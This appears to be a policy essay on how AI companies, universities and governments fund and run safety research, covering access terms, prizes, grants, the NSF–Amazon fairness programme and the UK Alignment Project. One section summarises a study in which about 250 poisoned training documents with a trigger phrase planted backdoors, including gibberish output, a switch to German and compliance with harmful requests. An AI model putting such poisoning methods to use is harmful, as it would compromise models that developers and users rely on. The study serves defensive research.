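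Terms of use may even forbid the research that credits would pay for. They commonly prohibit customers from evading a model's safeguards or asking for dangerous material, and a safety researcher may need to do both. A company that detects this can suspend her account, whether or not it knows she was doing research. Facebook did something similar in July 2021, when it removed the accounts of misinformation researchers who were collecting political advertisements with software it hadn't authorised, according to *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*.

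In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for safety research done in good faith, provided they follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. This would help academics who have no agreement with the company, who are the most likely to study a topic it dislikes. But the company might still decide who counted as acting in good faith, unless an independent body did.

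Partners in a joint project can solve this problem more easily. Their contract can list the accounts, the permitted tests and the period they cover, and state that these permissions override the ordinary terms of use. The company should also tell the team that runs its automated abuse detection, because the system may otherwise suspend a researcher's account when testing begins.

### A joint study that needed little private access

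An October 2025 study of data poisoning shows how partners can avoid much of the access problem. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful documents in the text a model learns from. The aim may be to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a particular phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to compromise a language model. Three of the 13 authors worked at Anthropic, four at the UK AI Security Institute and six at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Two of the AI Security Institute researchers also belonged to a group at Oxford, and one of the Anthropic researchers was also at ETH Zurich.

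The paper lists four core contributors and four senior advisers. Each group had two members from the AI Security Institute, one from Anthropic and one from the Turing Institute. Anthropic's staff were therefore involved in both the main work and the supervision, but were a minority in each group. Readers' questions went to the AI Security Institute, a government body.

For the main experiment, the team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

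Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, although 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack worked on that model even though it had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

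The team also tested other attacks on existing models. They trained Pythia, an openly available model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and, through its public API, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to test whether a trigger could make a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching attack, so a backdoor won't necessarily survive in a finished product.

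The partners could do all this without giving the academics access to Anthropic's commercial models. Because they prepared the training data themselves, they knew exactly which documents each model was trained on, which the academics in the Meta study never knew for certain. The partners' result also concerned every developer, so it didn't embarrass Anthropic in particular. The AI Security Institute (*Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*), Anthropic and the Oxford group (Davies and Gal, 2025) all publicised it in similar terms.

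This study is good evidence that a company, a public body and academics can do demanding safety research together, but weak evidence of how they would behave if the company's own product failed. It also leaves open whether 250 documents could create a more dangerous backdoor in a much larger commercial model, after the company had filtered its data and trained the model to be safe. Testing this would require access to a company's training process.

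### Safeguards on access

Academics should preregister their analysis, and the company should register its side of the experiment. For the leak test, it could name the exact version of the chatbot, list the features it has switched off, and promise to keep that version unchanged. If it had to make an urgent repair, it would record the date and the reason. Such a record would have exposed the problem with the account histories on the first day, provided the company listed the features honestly.

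The partners can also register the conditions for stopping an experiment, so that readers can tell whether a stop was meant to protect people or the company. In the election study, the team would have ended an experimental change if it reduced people's intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points. They checked this and several other limits on 26 October 2020 and found no reason to stop.

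Code review can find errors in how the company processes its data, but correct code can still run on incomplete records. The professor could test for this by holding 50 conversations with the chatbot under invented names and looking for them in the records she receives. If the company had left out 5% of conversations at random, at least one of hers would be missing about 92% of the time. A company that deliberately removed embarrassing conversations would be harder to catch, so some of the 50 should contain an apparent leak.

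An outside observer can report pressure that never appears in a paper. Wagner's 500 hours would be far too expensive for a $50,000 grant, but one observer could follow several projects and attend only the meetings about data access and the main results. The observer should also be able to interview engineers without their managers present. Wagner suggested legal protection for company researchers who share more about internal workings. A contract could provide some of this protection by giving engineers written permission to volunteer anything relevant to the agreed question.

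The election study had one safeguard that safety researchers shouldn't copy without changes. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication, which made it harder for them to interfere. In the leak test, that rule would leave customers' addresses exposed for months. The professor should report the flaw to the company's security staff at once, but its managers should still wait for the manuscript.

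The company should promise researchers access to the chatbot for a fixed term that outlasts the experiment. The term could run until six months after publication, so that the researchers can correct mistakes, answer reviewers and let another group repeat the main test. The company could still suspend a stolen or misused account, but it would have to restore the project's access afterwards. If it wanted to retire the chatbot sooner, it could keep one copy running for the researchers or leave a copy with an organization that both sides trust.

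## When does public money improve a partnership, and what should it buy?

A government could help with the leak test by rewarding the professor if it works, paying her costs whether or not it does, or running the competition that decides who gets the company's money. A reward may encourage effort that no contract can require, while a publicly run competition can stop a company from choosing who studies its products.

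### A public prize for success

Pereira considers a prize, z, that a government pays when a joint project succeeds. If it goes to a university whose effort is hidden, the academics add it to the value of a success and work harder:

eu = ((1 − k)/cu)·(VU + z)

The prize moves money from taxpayers to the partners, so the sum itself is neither a gain nor a loss to society. But taxes also do some damage, for instance by discouraging work. The cost of public funds, λ, is this extra loss for each unit of money raised. If λ is 0.2, a prize of £1 costs society 20p. The net gain to society is

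social gain = p·(VF + VU − λ·z) − the cost of both efforts

In the running example, a joint body that can verify only the company's effort chooses a project at x = 0.78, which succeeds with probability 0.61. If the government offers the university a prize of 0.2, the body can rely less on the topic to motivate the academics. It moves the project to x = 0.61, closer to the company's favourite, and the probability of success rises to 0.70.

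Without counting the prize money, the joint gain rises by 0.024, from 0.533 to 0.557. The government expects to pay 0.70 × 0.2, or about 0.14, so the prize is worth paying only if λ is below about 0.17 (0.024 / 0.14).

A smaller prize can be worth paying at a slightly higher λ, but no prize to the university is worthwhile here once λ reaches mf/mu − 1, which is 0.25. The benefit is small even when public funds are fairly cheap. At λ = 0.1, the best prize is about 0.22 and raises the net gain by about 2%.

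The value of a prize depends heavily on whose effort is hidden. The table shows the effect of a prize of 0.2 under a joint body. The joint gain excludes the prize money.

| Hidden effort | Who gets the prize | Probability of success | Joint gain | Expected payment | Worth paying if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | University | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.640 → 0.630 | 0.18 | Never |
| Company's | Company | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.595 → 0.615 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
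| University's | University | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.533 → 0.557 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Both | University | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.470 → 0.515 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

If a contract can already require the right effort, a publicly funded prize is wasteful. The partners count the prize as a gain, even though it is only a transfer from taxpayers, so they work harder than the result is worth.

When both partners' efforts are hidden, their own remedies (a revenue share and a more academic topic) weaken the company's effort. A public prize is most useful in this case because it doesn't have that effect.

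Pereira concludes that a prize makes sense if the hidden effort matters enough, a success is valuable enough and public funds are cheap enough. Pereira also concludes that only one partner should receive the prize. The proof of the second conclusion assumes that the partners have compromised on the topic and would adjust it again in response to the prize.

That proof doesn't cover the running example with both efforts hidden, because the partners stay at the company's favourite project. If public funds cost nothing, a prize of 1.0 to the university and 0.6 to the company would raise both efforts to 0.8, the level a contract would set if it could. Rewarding only the university is best in this example if λ is at least 0.25. The rule is therefore reasonable advice when public money is expensive, but it doesn't hold in general.

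### Benefits to people outside the partnership

Pereira's calculation counts only what a success is worth to the two partners. Pereira treats the resulting conditions as a minimum, since a government has more reason to pay if other people benefit too. Safety research often benefits other people. For example, customers are better off if the chatbot stops giving out their addresses, and other developers can use the test.

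Let E be the value of a success to everyone outside the partnership. With the university's effort hidden, the prize of 0.2 raises the probability of success by about 0.087, so outsiders gain 0.087·E. The prize is then worth paying if

λ < 0.17 + 0.625·E

If E is 0.5, a third of what a success is worth to the partners, the limit rises from 0.17 to about 0.48.

The argument also no longer depends on effort being hidden. Partners who can verify everything will still do too little, because they ignore the benefit to outsiders when they decide how much work the contract should require. With full verification and E at 0.3, a small prize is worth paying as long as λ is below about 0.19.

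Public money can do far more by changing the topic the partners study. On their own, they would turn down the study of chatbot addiction, which was worth 0.3 to the company, 0.4 to the university and 3 to the public. A prize of 0.8 to the university would make their joint gain from it 0.551, slightly more than the 0.533 they could get from their best ordinary project. The probability of success would be about 0.68, so the government would expect to pay 0.54 for a public benefit of about 2. That would be worthwhile even if λ were as high as 1.

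The company would lose about 0.08 on this study, since it would do much of the work for a result it barely wants. It would need a fixed payment of about 0.2, from the university or the government, to do as well as it would alone.

The figure of 3 is invented, and a real government would have to estimate it before anyone had done the research. Officials could easily overrate a fashionable risk. They may also have their own reasons to avoid a topic, such as failures in an AI system their department uses. But the size of the difference suggests that governments should first look for useful topics that neither partner would choose, and worry less about adding a bonus to projects that academics already like.

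### What a grant can buy

Most public research money comes as grants, which recipients keep whether or not the project succeeds. In Pereira's model, a fixed grant therefore has no effect on hidden effort. The academics choose an effort of 0.5·VU whether they receive £50,000 or £1 million.

A grant is still useful because it lets the work begin. A university can't easily hire a student for three years on the chance of a prize at the end. A government offering a prize would also have to define success in advance, and would face the same difficulty as a company that offers a bonus for finding a failure.

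Grants are not always paid in advance. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. The standard agreement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department, requires recipients to carry out and pay for activities before claiming the money back.

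These rules protect taxpayers against a team that takes the money and does nothing, but they do little about effort the department cannot observe. They also favour organisations with cash reserves. The department pays within 30 days of approving a claim, so a small non-profit could wait more than two months to recover a salary it paid at the start of a month.

The hope of another grant can motivate a researcher somewhat like a prize. An important discovery improves her chances in the next competition, even if her current grant pays nothing extra for it. This gives her a reason to work harder only if she expects the funder to hold another one.

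A fixed payment can also buy a promise that a court can verify. In the running example, if a company is in charge of the project, a government could pay it the 0.194 it would lose by accepting a joint body that can enforce its contribution. The partners' total gain would rise by 0.063, so the payment would be worthwhile if λ were below about 0.32. That limit is higher than the limit for any prize to the university when only the university's effort is hidden.

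Pereira also recommends public support for joint governance and staff exchanges between companies and universities. The same reasoning applies to other verifiable work that the partners undervalue. A government could pay a second laboratory to repeat the leak test, or fund the monthly tests after the chatbot's release.

### The National Science Foundation and Amazon

Public bodies can also separate the people who pay for research from those who choose it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic computer science in the United States, did this in a partnership with Amazon that began in 2019. Each planned to contribute $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI, such as preventing a hiring system from marking down women.

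The first call for proposals, the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019), offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects. The programme supported 21 projects in its first two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*.

The final call, the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021), barred Amazon from taking part in the review, watching it or reading the proposals. Until the NSF had chosen the winners, Amazon received only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and how many fell into each rating category. The NSF then gave Amazon the winners' names, contact details and budgets so that the company could pay its share.

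Amazon's researchers could advise a project if the academics asked, but the academics did not have to follow the advice. The academics were also not allowed to give Amazon any information they didn't intend to make public. Someone who worked for Amazon could join a proposal only if their main job was elsewhere and they took part in that role.

The call set the same terms for every project:

- **Software.** Researchers had to release their code under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use it, even in a closed commercial product. They could not use licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code too, unless both funders agreed to an exception.
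- **Inventions.** Researchers could apply for patents. But they had to give both the NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence, which each could pass on to others.
- **Publication.** Researchers had to publish all results, data and software promptly. They could delay data and software that described an invention while they applied for a patent.

The terms gave Amazon no right to review papers. This was public before anyone applied, and it is better for academics than most publication clauses in clinical trials. The patent licence slightly favoured Amazon, since a rival would have to negotiate for rights that Amazon received automatically. Robert Margetta, an NSF spokesman, said the foundation had checked that the programme gave Amazon no competitive advantage.

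Amazon was less separate from the projects after the NSF had selected them. It paid its half of the funding through its own contracts or gifts, and could ask for reports, calls and site visits. Each funder managed its agreements at its own discretion, and the call for proposals had no rule for what would happen if Amazon stopped paying. Even a project the NSF chose without Amazon's influence could therefore have depended on Amazon for part of its money.

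Independence also meant less collaboration. The programme did not promise researchers any of Amazon's private data or models, so an academic studying why an Amazon product treated two groups differently would have received money, but not necessarily the records she needed.

### Can a sponsor shape research without choosing the winners?

Some academics objected from the start. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington said that corporate sponsors were "piggybacking" on the NSF's peer review, as Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows* reported in 2019. Weber also pointed out that researchers who refused Amazon's money would have to stay out of a federal programme designed for their field. Sarah Roberts of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house.

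Their concern followed a recent finding by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini that Amazon's facial recognition software was worse than products from IBM and Microsoft at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon, which disputed the study's methods, was now helping to pay for research on the same kind of problem.

The strongest evidence of Amazon's influence is the wording of the calls for proposals. Both the first and last calls described projects that would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Amazon sells such systems and would benefit from greater public trust in them, as Brookings noted. Reviewers can choose only among the proposals they receive, and a researcher who thinks a system shouldn't exist may see little point in applying.

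The 2021 call also required a lead researcher with expertise in computer science and a project that showed "computational innovation", so a law professor could not have led a study of whether the police should use facial recognition at all. But the NSF's computer science directorate helped run the programme and might have set these requirements without Amazon, so they aren't clear evidence of Amazon's influence.

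Some of the projects were uncomfortable for technology companies. One tested whether members of the public could pool records of how an online AI system had treated them to discover discrimination that no single user could detect. People could use this method on any company's services, including Amazon's.

Brookings found no reason to think that the partnership had compromised the NSF's independence, and none of the grant winners it contacted had concerns about the selection. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the winners had all been willing to take Amazon's money and had benefited from the process. Brookings also disclosed that it receives donations from both the NSF and Amazon. We would learn more about Weber's objection by interviewing researchers who had decided not to apply.

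Amazon also gained access to people. Winners had to send someone to meetings with the other teams, and Margetta said Amazon would host the one in Seattle. Amazon could offer students internships, and the call directed researchers to the company's separate research awards. These contacts may well have been useful to everyone involved, but they also gave researchers a reason to stay on good terms with Amazon, even though it had no vote on their grants.

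### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, deals more directly with AI safety. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. By February 2026 it had £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 teams to submit full proposals and made 60 awards. If the teams shared the whole fund, the average award was about £450,000. About one in 13 applications succeeded, but more than half of the invited teams won awards.

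Between the two stages, the institute assigned each shortlisted team a "Research Sponsor", a government researcher on its staff who worked with the team for four weeks. Teams used this time to refine their plans and budgets, and to explain more clearly how their research would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. A separate panel, rather than the sponsor, then judged each proposal. It included expert reviewers and a board that compared their assessments.

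This help probably made the competition more open to people from other fields. An economist may have a good idea about how to control AI systems without knowing which experiments AI safety researchers have already tried. One of the awards went to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, who apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI.

The drawback is that 101 teams revised their ideas with advice from one organisation. Applicants will naturally take advice from someone who works for the funder, so a sponsor can influence proposals without having a vote. The institute also set the research priorities, with guidance from a board of seven advisers, one of whom worked at Google DeepMind, although Google wasn't among the funders. Public selection removes the company's preferences but introduces some of the government's.

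### How far OpenAI was from the selection

OpenAI announced its contribution alongside the awards, after experts had reviewed the proposals. OpenAI said that its money did not affect the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. At the average award size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects.

The timing makes this claim credible for the first round. OpenAI could not have shaped a call that had closed five months earlier. Unless someone told them privately, applicants also didn't know OpenAI would be a funder, so they had no reason to tailor their proposals to it.

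The fund's rules, however, do not require companies to stay out of the selection. The AI Security Institute allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon joined at the start and could have done this, but the institute hasn't said whether they did. OpenAI therefore chose to stay out of the selection, whereas the NSF made this a condition of Amazon's role in its programme.

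| | NSF–Amazon programme | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | A joint call in the names of both funders | The institute's priorities, with guidance from outside advisers |
| Company's role in selection | None, and no access to proposals | Each funder may score proposals; OpenAI says it had no influence |
| Help with proposals | No assigned adviser | Four weeks with a government researcher |
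| Length of projects | Up to three years | Usually 6 to 24 months, but 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly |
| Publication terms | The same for every project, and published in the call | May differ according to which funder pays |

A fund could combine the better features of both if its rules kept companies out of the selection process and it accepted their money only after the review. The second condition would be hard to repeat every year, because regular sponsors would soon be able to predict what the fund supports and could decide whether to contribute on that basis.

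### The terms of the UK grants

It is harder to say what the Alignment Project's researchers may publish, because there is no single contract. The standard agreement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology covers only projects the department pays for. Teams funded by a company or charity may sign an agreement with different terms.

The department's agreement defines confidential information to include anything the parties develop while carrying out the funded work, unless an exception applies, such as the information already being public. Read literally, this could cover the findings themselves. Whether researchers can publish them depends on what the confidentiality clause allows them to disclose, so a team should make sure the clause clearly permits scientific papers. An instruction to publish promptly, like the NSF's, would remove the doubt.

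The agreement also lets the government end a grant "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the researchers. The department shortened the notice period for this from three months to 30 working days, or about six weeks. A government has less commercial reason than a company to stop unwelcome research, but it may change its priorities after an election or a budget cut.

Short projects reduce this risk but also limit what researchers can study. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly. The institute asked teams to start within about two weeks of signing, and one applicant complained that this left no time to recruit anyone. These conditions suit people who already have a job and a well-developed plan, but not a doctoral student or a search for failures that nobody has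 thought of.

### The second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that applications for the next round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology repeated this. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. It mentioned further grant programmes for academics but did not name a replacement.

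The institute's Challenge Fund was not a full substitute. It dates from March 2025, before the Alignment Project began, and offers at most £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. It also focuses on security problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

The institute gave no reason for the change, so we have no basis for blaming a funder. But the delay does harm even if a better programme follows. Unsuccessful teams may have spent months improving their proposals for a competition that didn't open. Successful teams lost the chance to earn a further grant in that competition through good work.

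OpenAI's approach of paying for proposals that a public body has already reviewed also depends on that body continuing to review them. The company-run AI Safety Fund lost its independent administrator, and the Alignment Project's pause shows that government involvement doesn't guarantee continuity either. Governments could commit to funding proposal reviews for several years, even if they decide the size of the grants each year. Reviewing costs much less than research, and other funders could then pay for good proposals when public money was short.

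### Does public money add to company spending or replace it?

Public money achieves less if a company responds by spending less of its own. In the running example, a company that gives the university 20% of its revenue raises the academics' effort from 0.3 to 0.4. Suppose the government then offers the university a prize of 0.2, and the company stops sharing its revenue. The academics' effort stays at 0.4. If the company's effort also stays the same, taxpayers pay 0.12 per project on average, and the company saves that amount.

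Neither programme provides good evidence on how often this happens. Amazon matched the NSF's money, but it already funded fairness research through its own awards. It could have paid for its half of the new programme by spending less on those awards, so we can't tell from the match whether its total spending on fairness research rose.

The evidence is a little better for OpenAI. Its £5.6 million ($7.5 million) arrived after the review and paid for projects the fund could not otherwise afford, so it added to the fund. It may not have added to OpenAI's total spending on outside research, because the company might have given the same money to universities directly. In that case, the main effect of the public programme was to change who chose the projects. That could still be a good use of public money, since the government would have secured independent project selection for the cost of running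 a review.

Company money can also replace public money. The NSF's half of the fairness programme was about $3.3 million a year, a tiny part of the $868 million it requested for AI in 2021. When the programme ended, the NSF planned to continue the work within its general computer science budget. Brookings warned that fairness research would then have no clear budget line, making it hard to tell whether the government had kept up its spending after Amazon's contribution stopped.

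Funders sometimes try to avoid paying for work that would happen anyway by asking applicants whether they need the money. The Challenge Fund, for example, asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This may discourage a team that already has a sponsor, but any applicant has a reason to say that she can't do the work without the grant.

The Alignment Project could provide better evidence at little cost. The institute turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and some of them were presumably almost as good as the weakest winners. In two years it could ask both groups whether they did the research and who paid for it. If most of the rejected teams did the research with money from AI companies, the public grants probably replaced a lot of company spending. If most gave up, the grants paid for research that companies would not have supported.
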